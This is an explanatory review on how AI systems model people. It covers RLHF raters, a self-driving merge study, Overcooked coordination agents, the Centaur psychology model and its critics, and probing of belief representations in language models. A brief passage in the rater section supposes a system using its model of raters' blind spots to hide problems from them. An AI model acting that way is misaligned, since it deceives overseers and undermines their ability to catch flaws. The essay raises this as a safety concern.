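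Other AI systems could help raters. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which criticism written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In other experiments, two models argued for opposing answers, and training them to be more persuasive helped human judges identify the truth. But raters then need a reason to trust the critic. They could instead question the system about what it did, but they would need a way to find out what it represents as true and express that in terms people understand. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity. It had detected flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on the errors that arose from ordinary RLHF.

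Choosing what to show raters also relies on at least a rough model of people, as surveys of feed users do. A written model of what raters tend to miss could help a company decide which outputs need slow expert review and which ones ordinary raters can judge. Lang and colleagues mention a similar compromise, in which a company combines a few expensive ratings based on complete information with many cheap ones based on less.

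A belief model can't entirely replace better information for raters. If no rater ever notices a security hole, the system can't learn from their ratings how much they would mind one, however well it models their beliefs. The most promising approach is therefore to help raters notice each kind of problem some of the time, and to use a belief model to interpret the ratings in which they missed it. However, a system that models what its raters overlook could use that knowledge to hide problems from them, which is one argument for keeping models of people out of the systems those people audit.

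## A self-driving car that must merge: two ways to model the other driver

Raters judge an assistant after it has acted. Other drivers react to a self-driving car while it is still moving, so the car has to predict how they will respond to something it hasn't done yet. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, tested a mental-state model against a behavior predictor on this problem. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.)

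The self-driving car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, and two trucks ahead are blocking the middle and right lanes. Another driver is behind the car, in the middle or left lane. The car can let the driver pass and then merge into the left lane, or it can pull in ahead if the driver will slow down to make room. Pulling in ahead scores higher because the researchers reward progress. They designed the task so that predicting how the car affects the driver would matter.

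Letting half-trained cars fail around real people would have been expensive and dangerous, so every driver in the study was a computer program. The standard one planned five steps ahead to make progress while avoiding other cars, lane edges, the side of the road and sudden maneuvers. It was also given the car's plan in advance. The results therefore compare the methods under known conditions and don't show how they would perform in real traffic.

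The theory-of-mind car assumes that the driver maximizes a reward of this form:

driver's reward = Σ weight × feature

The features are the five concerns just listed, and inverse reinforcement learning estimates their weights from recorded driving. For each plan the car might follow, the model calculates the driver's best response, and the car picks the plan with the best result for itself. This is an explicit model of what the driver wants, but it has no variable for what the driver believes. It assumes the driver sees everything and knows what the car is about to do.

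Its main rival uses a behavior predictor, a neural network that predicts what the other driver will do from both cars' recent movements and the self-driving car's plan. The car then chooses a plan in the same way as the theory-of-mind car, so only the source of the predictions differs. A third, *model-free* design makes no predictions about the driver and learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

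The researchers trained the network on three kinds of data. *Off-policy* data came from a car that drove near the driver at a constant speed. *On-policy* data came from the car's own attempts at the task, with the network retrained after each batch. *Idealized* data added drives in which the car followed the best possible plan. The researchers could compute that plan only because they had written the driver's program.

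### The merge that the car never tried

Both models started with recordings of the driver alone on the road. With only this data, the theory-of-mind car could merge in front of the driver. Its model included a penalty for getting close to another car, so it could calculate that the driver would slow down if it pulled in ahead. The network had no examples of the driver reacting to other cars, so it predicted nearly the same driving whatever the merging car planned to do. As a result, the car using the network waited for the driver to pass.

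More off-policy data didn't help. The driver had reacted only mildly to a car at constant speed, and the network failed to extrapolate from this to the much stronger reaction that a merge provokes. More surprisingly, on-policy data didn't help either. The car began by waiting, so its own drives showed only how the driver behaves when a car waits. Retraining on those drives improved the network's predictions for that case, but the car kept waiting and so never collected data on how the driver would respond to a merge. Like Grace when she wanted to help Harold, the car needed to predict the effect of its own action.

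Idealized data broke this cycle. With about ten times as much data as the theory-of-mind car needed, the car using the network earned a similar reward, though on average it still let the other driver pass first. The model-free car used several orders of magnitude more data and still earned a much lower reward.

The comparison favored the theory-of-mind car in two ways. The simulated driver followed exactly the rule the car's model assumed, and the recordings of solitary driving happened to leave that model with some weight on avoiding collisions. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that with a different starting point, and data in which the car never influenced the driver, the theory-of-mind car could have become stuck as well. Real roads also offer data that the simulation lacked. People often merge in front of one another, and a network could learn from recordings of those merges what it would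 never learn from the car's own cautious driving.

### Drivers who break the assumptions

The researchers then changed the simulated driver so that the theory-of-mind model no longer described it accurately. One driver couldn't see cars in its blind spots. Another planned only one step ahead, and a nervous one swerved out of its lane if the self-driving car angled slightly toward it. A panicking driver went slowly and stopped whenever another car came within two car lengths behind it. An aggressive driver tried to stay in front of the self-driving car, and was designed to create dangerous situations for a car that expected it to yield.

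The driver with blind spots is the study's closest parallel to Sally in the false-belief task. This driver may act as if the lane is empty because it hasn't seen the self-driving car, but the model represents the driver as having seen it.

The theory-of-mind car did better than the network's car at first with every altered driver. The network caught up in most cases when it had enough data, including idealized data where the researchers could collect it, but it never did better than the theory-of-mind car.

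The researchers also trained both models on the standard driver, then tested them with the altered drivers without retraining. The panicking and shortsighted drivers were slower, which made merging easier, and the theory-of-mind car earned more than it had with the standard driver. The network did poorly with these two because their slower driving was unlike its training data. The theory-of-mind car also did better than the network with the aggressive driver and the one with blind spots. Both models did about as well as before with the nervous driver, who behaved much like the standard one.

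This is decent evidence that a few built-in assumptions about what people want can help under distribution shift, even when some of them are wrong. But several of the changes happened to make the merge easier, and all of them varied the same simulated driver. The test was much narrower than those researchers have run on language models, which measure transfer to new psychology tasks.

### Accurate predictions and useful ones

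The theory-of-mind car's success with the aggressive driver was partly luck. The car merged in front because its model predicted that the driver would slow down a good deal. The driver slowed less than that, but merging still scored higher over the whole drive than waiting. Both cars planned only a few steps ahead, and the benefits of merging came later, so the network's car kept waiting.

Suppose waiting is worth 1 point over the steps the car considers. Merging in front is worth 3 points if the driver brakes and −1 if the driver doesn't, because the cars come too close. After those steps, being in front is worth another 6 points and being behind is worth another 2.

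| Prediction | How far the car looks ahead | What it does | Points if the driver doesn't brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver won't brake (correct) | a few steps | waits | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| The driver will brake (wrong) | a few steps | merges | −1 + 6 = 5 |
| The driver won't brake (correct) | the whole drive | merges | −1 + 6 = 5 |

The wrong prediction helps only because it offsets the car's short-sighted planning. In another setting, the same error could make that planning worse, and Swamy and colleagues expect that a network with enough suitable data would usually outperform a misspecified theory-of-mind model. The points measure only what the car's designers chose to reward, so an aggressive merge can score well without being good for the other driver.

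In some tasks, accurate predictions hardly matter. In an earlier version of the study, the car came up behind a driver and tried to get them to move out of its lane. Most wrong predictions also showed the driver moving over, so they led to the right plan, and random predictions would have been as useful as accurate ones.

An agent can also make a correct prediction and fail to use it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents built on language models that play a cooking game with artificial partners. An agent may correctly infer that its partner has switched jobs and still carry on with a plan that the switch has made useless. The program in the paper keeps a probability for each job the partner might be doing and updates it by Bayes' rule. To judge how likely an action would be under each job,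 it uses the agent's own routines as a stand-in for the partner's, much as Gordon thinks people do with their own minds. When the partner's actions contradict a confident estimate, the agent makes a new plan. This greatly reduced the cases in which the agent was right about its partner but acted wrongly. Agents with simpler rules for when to replan could earn similar rewards, but only by replanning more than 100 times a game, roughly 100 times as often as this one.

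### Cooking with real people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, then serve the soup in a dish once it has cooked. They share every reward, and the kitchens are so cramped that they have to work around each other. The game has become the standard test of whether AI agents can cooperate with unfamiliar people. Researchers have also used it to test assistants that try to keep a person's options open without inferring the person's goal.

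At the time, the usual way to train a game-playing agent was *self-play*, in which it practices with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games such as Go, because an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent benefits when a human opponent makes a mistake. But in a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can ruin the agent's plan. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for its soup while their human partner filled the bottom one.

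Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and used half of them to train a network to imitate the players' moves. Its inputs included where the nearest onion was and which way the player was facing, but not what the player wanted or believed. The network predicted behavior crudely, and the researchers had to add a rule that made it move at random whenever it got stuck. They then trained an agent to cook alongside the network.

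Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation network scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two, where the network imitated people badly. In some cases, it did better with a person than two people did together. Even a rough behavior predictor can therefore make an agent more useful to people. But a program that used the network to plan its moves in detail got stuck in loops when it was tested with a slightly different imitation of a person. Detailed planning can increase the benefit of accurate predictions, but it also increases the harm from errors.

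The imitation network played erratically, so the agent may have succeeded because it had learned to cope with a wider range of situations, not because the network resembled a person. The researchers considered this explanation but thought it unlikely.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) makes it look more likely. Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained 32 self-play agents and saved three versions of each: a beginner, one halfway to its final score, and an expert. They then trained a new agent to cook with all of them, a method they call *Fictitious Co-Play*. The practice partners differed in skill and in habits, such as which way they walked around a counter, but none had learned from people.

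In games with 114 people, the new agent delivered more soup than one trained with an imitation network, and people preferred it as a partner. It also used the two pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favored one. Removing the saved earlier versions, which served as less skilled practice partners, cut average deliveries with a simulated person from 10.6 to 4.7. The comparison isn't entirely fair to human data, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of them to train their imitation network. A better imitation of people might have narrowed the gap. Still, variety among practice partners clearly provided much of the benefit that had seemed to come from human data.

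### The best agents of 2025 and 2026

Carroll and colleagues had also guessed that self-play might work better if an agent practiced in many different kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a generator that can produce about 10^17 kitchens. Their agent practiced only with itself, but in two kitchens it had never seen, it scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play did. E3T, an agent that predicts its partner's actions and had trained in those two kitchens, scored higher still. Yet people rated the agent trained in many kitchens higher than E3T. It bumped into them less and adapted more to what they were doing, even when their strategy was poor.

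Two agents from 2026 have the best published scores with people, but no study has compared them directly. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalize practice partners for entering certain states of the game, which forces them to find other ways to complete the task. The agent trained with these partners beat E3T, the agent from Jha and colleagues and several others in all five original kitchens. It also predicts its partner's actions, but this matters less than the variety of partners. In the hardest kitchen, removing the predictions lowered its average score with AI partners from 168 to 142, while removing the penalized partners lowered it to 38.

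In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train an agent with many partners in many kitchens. The agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move. When playing with people in two kitchens, it scored higher than five other agents, including Fictitious Co-Play and the one from Jha and colleagues. It predicted people's movements better than chance. Using a probe on its internal activity, the researchers could tell whether an AI partner was a beginner, intermediate or expert. When they applied the same probe to games with people, the results loosely matched how much experience the players said they had.

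This agent also behaves differently with different partners. In one situation, it puts its onion in the nearest pot if its partner is an expert, who is likely to add the last one. With a beginner, it finishes filling the other pot itself so that at least one soup gets cooked. This comes close to an implicit model of the partner's skill, though the researchers didn't alter the internal representation to check that it causes the change in behavior. They also found that the representation captures a broad level of skill, not a particular partner's intentions.

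Other recent systems represent more about their partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an agent that groups AI players into types, predicts what each type would do next, and adapts to whichever type best matches its partner. When paired with people in a more demanding version of the game, it outperformed earlier agents. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) put two people in a kitchen with one AI agent. The agent recognizes which of its training teams the current team resembles. Both agents represent a pattern of play, with no separate variables for what a person wants and what they believe.

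| Agent | Trained on recordings of people | What it predicts about its partner during play | People in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | yes | nothing explicitly | 60 |
| Strouse and colleagues | no | nothing explicitly | 114 |
| Jha and colleagues | no | nothing explicitly | 80 |
| Kang and colleagues | no | next action | 40 |
| Sheng and Paleja | no | which known team the current one resembles | 30 |
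| Zhang and colleagues | no | next state of the game, including the partner's move | 73 |

The methods that currently work best with human partners therefore predict behavior, with at most a rough implicit model of skill. *ToM2Vec* (2026) goes further and tests whether language-model agents can infer what a partner wants and what the partner thinks the agents are trying to do. It improved on an earlier method that inferred desires correctly 59% of the time and beliefs 47% of the time, but the partners were also language models.

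Overcooked may give an agent little reason to model minds. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so neither has a false belief about where the onions are, though they can still be wrong about each other's plans. *OvercookedV2* (2025) found that self-play agents fail with unfamiliar partners mostly because they meet situations they never practiced, not because the game requires difficult coordination. The game also doesn't test whether an agent accepts correction, because a player can't tell the agent to stop and can only work around it, as people learned to do with the inflexible self-play agents.

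The agents' designers also define success in advance. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions to the pot anyway, which makes the soup worthless. The paper proposes adding practice partners with different tastes, even if those tastes earn fewer points. This could teach an agent to go along with a preference for tomatoes without explicitly modeling what anyone wants, but the designers would first have to think of the tastes people might have.

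## Centaur, a language model trained to predict people in psychology experiments

The cooking agents had to predict people in one game. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to predict people in any experiment researchers can describe in words. They built a dataset, Psych-101, from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. In a gambling task, a typical line reports that the participant pressed a certain key and won 84 points.

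They then took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training adjusted only the new parameters, and only to make the participants' responses more probable, not the instructions or the rest of the text. The resulting model, Centaur, was designed to predict behavior. But Llama had already learned from an enormous amount of text written by and about people, so Centaur may have inherited an implicit model of human minds.

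### New people, new stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person did, so lower scores are better. With two options, a model that always gives each option 50% scores 0.69, and one that always gives 80% to the option the person chose scores 0.22.

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with Llama and with 14 cognitive science models, each specialized for a particular kind of task. Centaur beat the specialized model in all but one experiment. Its average score was 0.44 against their 0.56 (lower is better), which means it typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64% instead of 57%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialized models. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025)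 point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, but here each model used one set of parameters for everyone.

Three further tests used experiments that weren't in Psych-101. The first changed only the story of a task. In the training data, people sent spaceships to other planets to look for treasure, and the test had the same task with magic carpets. The second changed the structure of a gambling task by adding a third option. The third used logic problems based on the American law school admission test, a subject the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training data.

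| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| the participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| the cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| the number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| the whole subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur also did well in six more kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. The first two changes were mild, though. The magic carpet story didn't change the best strategy, and Psych-101 already had gambling tasks with two options and with more than three. The logic problems were a bigger change, and on those Centaur gave people's actual answers a typical probability of only 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

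### Predicting one step and predicting a whole session

In all these tests, Centaur saw everything the person had actually done so far and predicted only the next response. But an assistant that plans ahead has to predict a person's response to its first action, then the response to its second, and so on, relying only on its own earlier predictions.

Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 turns. The rule "people repeat their last choice" predicts most turns correctly, because a player who adapts to the swap switches options only about once. But a simulated player who follows the rule never adapts. When the researchers let Centaur play by itself, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it stuck with the losing option to the end. Llama, which was worse at predicting single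 turns, adapted more convincingly. A standard learning model simulated the players in this comparison, so it is weaker evidence about real people than the next two.

In a gambling task that Centaur had trained on, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they find out. Centaur, playing alone, didn't reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had reported that on the same task Centaur earned about as many points as people do (54 against 53) and explored uncertain options about as much. These findings can both be true, since totals can match even if the turn-by-turn pattern doesn't. Centaur was also tested on a card-sorting task that wasn't in its training data, in which people have to discover an unstated rule that changes without warning. A specialized model predicted people better than Centaur did. Playing alone, Centaur made far more mistakes than people do, because it both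 kept using old rules and dropped correct ones.

### Taking away the instructions

A model could also score well by picking up on habits in the data, such as a tendency to alternate between two keys, without using the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested for this in the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always press J, or deleted everything except the list of keys the person had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialized models in all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and in two when it had only the list of keys. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

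The result with only the keys is the most troubling of the three. Missing instructions are often easy to reconstruct, because the rest of the transcript describes each choice and its payoff. The order to press J is a strange test of a predictor, which should ignore the order because the participants never received it and the transcript shows them pressing other keys. Centaur did worse in every altered condition than with the full text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

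Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated this kind of test on a larger scale. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, then tested eight of them on 27 experiments, removing information step by step. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When the researchers also blanked out what people had seen and won, so that "a small white triangle" became "a shape", but kept the layout of the text, the models did slightly worse than guessing. With only past choices left, they did worse still. Habits therefore explain some of the models' success in a few tasks but not in general. These models were relatives of Centaur, not Centaur itself, though several predicted new participants just as well.

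The same paper has less encouraging results on new situations. The smaller models predicted new participants about equally well, but their accuracy varied widely on 18 experiments of kinds they hadn't trained on. Only three of the 14 beat the best ordinary language model on these experiments, though that model hadn't trained on Psych-101. Larger models transferred better. More participants in the same experiments would add little. Oh and Gobet suspect that more kinds of experiment would help most.

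### Superhuman memory and the missing theory

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave Centaur tasks that no person could do. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a 2025 *Science* news article, it recalled up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people commonly recall about seven. They could also make it respond within a millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), they argue that the model lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, and that even successful prediction wouldn't explain anything.

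The memory result matters for AI assistants because one that predicts its user will remember a 20-digit account number after a single glance will give bad help, however well it predicts choices between gambles. But this doesn't clearly favor modeling beliefs and desires. An explicit model built on the assumption that people remember everything they see would make the same mistake. Centaur lacks a fact about human memory that designers could add to either kind of system.

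In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behavior "sans cognition". A theory of the mind rules out some patterns of behavior. For example, no serious theory allows memories that become easier to retrieve the longer they go unused, but a network like Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the real one if it were in the data. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026), they add that Centaur's 160 tasks are all the same task, because each time it reads the beginning of a story about someone taking part in an experiment and predicts how the story continues, rather than taking part itself.

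The description seems right, and it is a serious objection if the goal is a theory of cognition. It is less serious if the goal is prediction, because a system that could correctly finish any story about a person would be very useful. Whether a system could do that without keeping track of what the characters believe is still disputed, and the description doesn't settle it. The point about ruling things out matters more in practice, because a system can use a theory's restrictions to predict behavior where it has no data, though this is also where a wrong theory does the most harm.

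Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, also weaken the case for human-like mechanisms. They gave other language models a description of the spaceship task, without training them on it, and some matched human behavior almost as well as Centaur did. If quite different systems can match people about equally well, a good match is weak evidence of how any of them works.

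### What Centaur's makers reply

In their 2025 paper, Binz and colleagues respond to the complaint that prediction isn't explanation with a case study in which Centaur helped them find an explanation. People had chosen between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't. In all the examples they examined, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that blends the two considerations fits the data as well as Centaur does and takes only a few lines to write down. For this one task, Centaur led the researchers to an explicit account of how people weigh evidence that can be used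 without Centaur.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a dataset with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. On new tasks from this dataset, Centaur again predicted people better than the model it was built from, by a small but consistent margin that averaged 0.28 standard deviations. This result counters the charge that Centaur only memorized its training experiments, but it doesn't address Bowers's tests, which were much further from anything the model had seen.

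In the same study, training raw language models to be helpful assistants made them worse at predicting people, which is a problem for anyone who wants one model to do both well. This happened in every family of models tested, and the gap between the raw and assistant versions has widened in newer generations. Telling a model the participant's age, gender, nationality and similar facts hardly improved its predictions of that individual.

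Past behavior is more informative than such facts. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people each complete several kinds of tasks, from gambling to dividing money, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. It beat Centaur even when the tasks differed in kind. On gambles and similar tradeoffs, it scored 0.72 against Centaur's 0.80 (lower is better), although an ordinary language model reached 0.74. The gain depended on seeing the same person's earlier choices. The researchers also probed the model's internal activity and found signs of lasting tendencies. A tendency to share money fairly is closer to a preference than to a habit of pressing one key, so this is a step toward an implicit model of what someone wants, but not of what they believe.

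*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur outside the psychology laboratory, on nine studies of how programmers read code. Participants had answered questions such as what a program would print or how readable it was. Centaur predicted their answers better than Llama in seven studies, about equally well in one and slightly worse in one. Averaged over all responses, Centaur scored 1.63 and Llama 1.85. Centaur also relied more than Llama on the code and the task description, and less on the person's earlier answers.

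Centaur's training did transfer to an unfamiliar subject, but some of the transfer was shallow. Its lead grew when the researchers removed all the useful information, apparently because it had learned from Psych-101 that answers tend to be a single character. The study also did not compare Centaur with a specialized model of programmers, so it shows that training on psychology experiments helps, but not that a theory of how people read code would do worse.

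### When the rules change

Binz and colleagues hope that future models of this kind will predict how the public responds to new policies. Economists have long argued that records of past behavior are least reliable for such predictions. In *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction*, Jacob Marschak (1953) described a firm that has always paid the same tax. Its manager can find the most profitable level of output from past records without knowing why it is most profitable. But if the government is about to change the tax for the first time, the records aren't enough, and the manager has to work out how customers and costs will affect profits under the new tax.

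Robert Lucas (1976) used this point to criticize the models that governments were using to choose policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, he argued that the models' equations summarized what people had done under the old policies. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the equations that were supposed to predict its effects.

Take Rosa, who is starting work at $40,000 a year. She will work for 40 years and be retired for 20, and she wants to spend the same amount every year of her life. Ignore interest and taxes. If she expects a state pension of $10,000 a year, she can spend $30,000 a year throughout, so she saves $10,000. In general,

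annual saving = (income − expected pension) / 3

Suppose everyone is like Rosa except in income, and the pension has always been $10,000. A behavior predictor trained on their records will learn that people save $3,333 less than a third of their income, which is correct for every income. The $3,333 is due to the pension, but the predictor can't learn that from the records because the pension has never changed.

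Now the government cuts the pension to $4,000 for new workers.

| What Rosa thinks | What the old pattern predicts she saves | What she saves | What she can spend each year in retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| no cut has happened, and she is right | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| the cut is permanent | $10,000 | $12,000 | $28,000 |
| the cut has an even chance of being reversed (it isn't) | $10,000 | $11,000 | $26,000 |
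| no cut has happened, because she hasn't heard | $10,000 | $10,000 | $24,000 |

Rosa wants the same thing in every row, but her saving changes with her beliefs. A forecaster who knows what she wants and believes can predict her saving even under a pension that nobody has ever had. In the last row, the old pattern predicts her saving correctly only because she doesn't know about the cut. She most needs help in that row, but predicting her saving perfectly would give a system no reason to tell her.

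The example assumes that the explicit model is correct. If Rosa actually saves whatever share of her pay her employer sets aside by default, she will still save $10,000 after the cut, and the behavior predictor will be right and the economist wrong. A reform might also change what people want, for instance by making them more anxious about old age. Lucas's argument shows that patterns in behavior can break when the rules change, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular theory of beliefs and preferences will hold up any better.

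Centaur also has an advantage over the equations Lucas criticized, because it can take an announcement of the reform as input and was trained on people's responses to many different sets of rules. Marschak's manager could have learned the effect of taxes from the records if taxes had changed often. Similarly, a predictor trained on behavior under enough different rules might learn how people respond to rules in general. This fits Oh and Gobet's suspicion that variety matters more than volume.

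### Economic theories against machine learning

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested how well economic theories and machine learning carry over from one group of people to another. The theories included prospect theory, in which people feel losses more keenly than gains and give too much weight to small probabilities. The machine-learning methods were standard ones with no built-in assumptions about people. The data showed how participants in 44 groups valued gambles, such as the sure amount that someone finds as attractive as a 50% chance of $100. Machine learning predicted better when the researchers trained and tested on the same group, but the economic theories predicted better when the training and test groups were different.

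One likely reason is that different studies use different gambles. Once its few parameters are estimated, prospect theory gives a prediction for any prize. A random forest, one of the machine-learning methods, averages values from its training data, so it can't predict a value above the highest one there, even for a much larger prize.

Centaur's test with a third gambling option gave the opposite result. The specialized model, which had been fitted to a two-option task, scored 0.98 on the three-option one, barely better than the 1.10 for guessing. Llama scored 0.62 without training on such data. The machine-learning methods that Andrews and colleagues tested started with no knowledge of people, whereas Llama had been trained on a great deal of text about them. So the economists' result is good evidence against learning from scratch on narrow data, but weak evidence about large language models.

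Designers can also combine a theory of how people decide with machine learning. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) started from a theory in which people weigh a gamble's average payoff together with a few imagined outcomes. They fed the theory's predictions into a machine-learning system, which learned when to correct them. The combination won a prediction competition, and on large datasets it beat both neural networks and dozens of purely theoretical models. It also predicted well in experimental settings it hadn't trained on. Where data are scarce, the system can still rely on the theory for a reasonable guess. This looks more promising than either approach alone, at least for choices between gambles.

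### A decisive test

None of these studies tests a behavior predictor on a problem like forecasting Rosa's savings. A decisive test would change the rules in a way that makes the old pattern wrong, and would vary whether people know about the change separately from whether it happens. Researchers could build a savings game in which players earn, save and retire within an hour and are paid according to how well they live in the game. After many rounds under one pension, some players would face a cut they know about, and others a cut they don't. A third group would hear of a cut that the researchers later cancel. A predictor that has learned how people respond to rules should forecast more saving in the first and third groups, by roughly the right amount, and no change in the second.

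The game would have to be new, because a language model's training data may include descriptions of any published experiment. The researchers should record every forecast before anyone plays, and the predictor should forecast whole sessions as well as single choices. They should compare its forecasts with those of an explicit model fitted to the same earlier rounds, and with the simple forecast that nothing will change. They would also need to test many different rule changes, since a wrong model can predict the effect of one correctly by luck, as the self-driving car's did with the aggressive driver.

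If the explicit model consistently predicted best, designers would have a strong reason to model beliefs and desires explicitly. If Centaur or a successor predicted best, designers would have little reason to do so for prediction, though its accuracy might come from an implicit model of them. If the forecast that nothing will change were more accurate than both, people would be following habits that neither approach had captured, and an assistant should be slow to assume that Rosa has a plan.

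## Looking for beliefs inside language models

Researchers can't tell from Centaur's forecasts whether it tracks what people believe, but they can look for beliefs directly when a model's internal workings are public. A language model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers, then revises each list in a series of steps called *layers*, using the lists for earlier words. If the model represents what a character in a story believes, the numbers should contain that information, and changing it should change the model's answers about the character.

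### Reading a belief with a probe

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang looked for beliefs in two small open models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, using stories from the BigToM dataset. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains, fed the text to each model and recorded its internal activity at the last word.

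| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True in fact? | True according to Noor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| no | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | no |
| no | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | yes |

A probe turns the recorded numbers x into a probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

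Here w · x multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match one of the last two columns as closely as possible. The language model doesn't change. The researchers then test the probe on stories it wasn't trained on.

Zhu and colleagues trained two probes on each of the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one word to another. One probe predicted the facts and the other predicted the character's belief. In Mistral-7B, the fact probes worked on many heads. Most of the belief probes did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

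Noor's belief is harder to decode than the facts because it depends on both which milk the statement mentions and whether she saw the swap. The facts depend only on the first. A probe that could read only the facts would be right about Noor in half of the rows, and no weighted sum of the two separate inputs gets more than three rows out of four. Accuracy above 75% therefore suggests that the model had already combined them. The margin is small, though, and some of it may be luck, because the researchers found these heads by searching through hundreds.

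A probe can also pick up something that only correlates with the right answer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their training statements included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, because the probes had found something that matched truth only in sentences without "not".

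Researchers can guard against some of these errors by checking that a new probe trained on shuffled labels does no better than chance, testing the original probe on wordings that weren't in its training data, or comparing it with a classifier given only the text. But even a probe that passes every check shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

### Changing the belief

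To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change that information inside the model and see whether its answers change. One method is *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes its answer. Zhu and colleagues took their pattern from a probe that distinguished all four rows of the table. The pattern pushed the activity toward the last row, where Noor believes the statement but it is false. They then asked the models to choose between two answers about what the characters believed.

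| Model | Steering | Right when the character saw the change | Right when the character missed it | Right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | toward a false belief | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B | toward a false belief | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Random patterns hardly changed the answers, so the direction of the push mattered. But the last column shows that the false-belief scores overstate how much steering helped DeepSeek-7B. Steering made it more often choose the answer that differs from the facts, whether or not the character had missed anything. Mistral-7B got more stories right in both versions. The push was the same in each version, so it can't have given the model any information about which version it was reading. Mistral-7B must already have had that information, and a bias toward the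 facts had kept it from affecting the answers.

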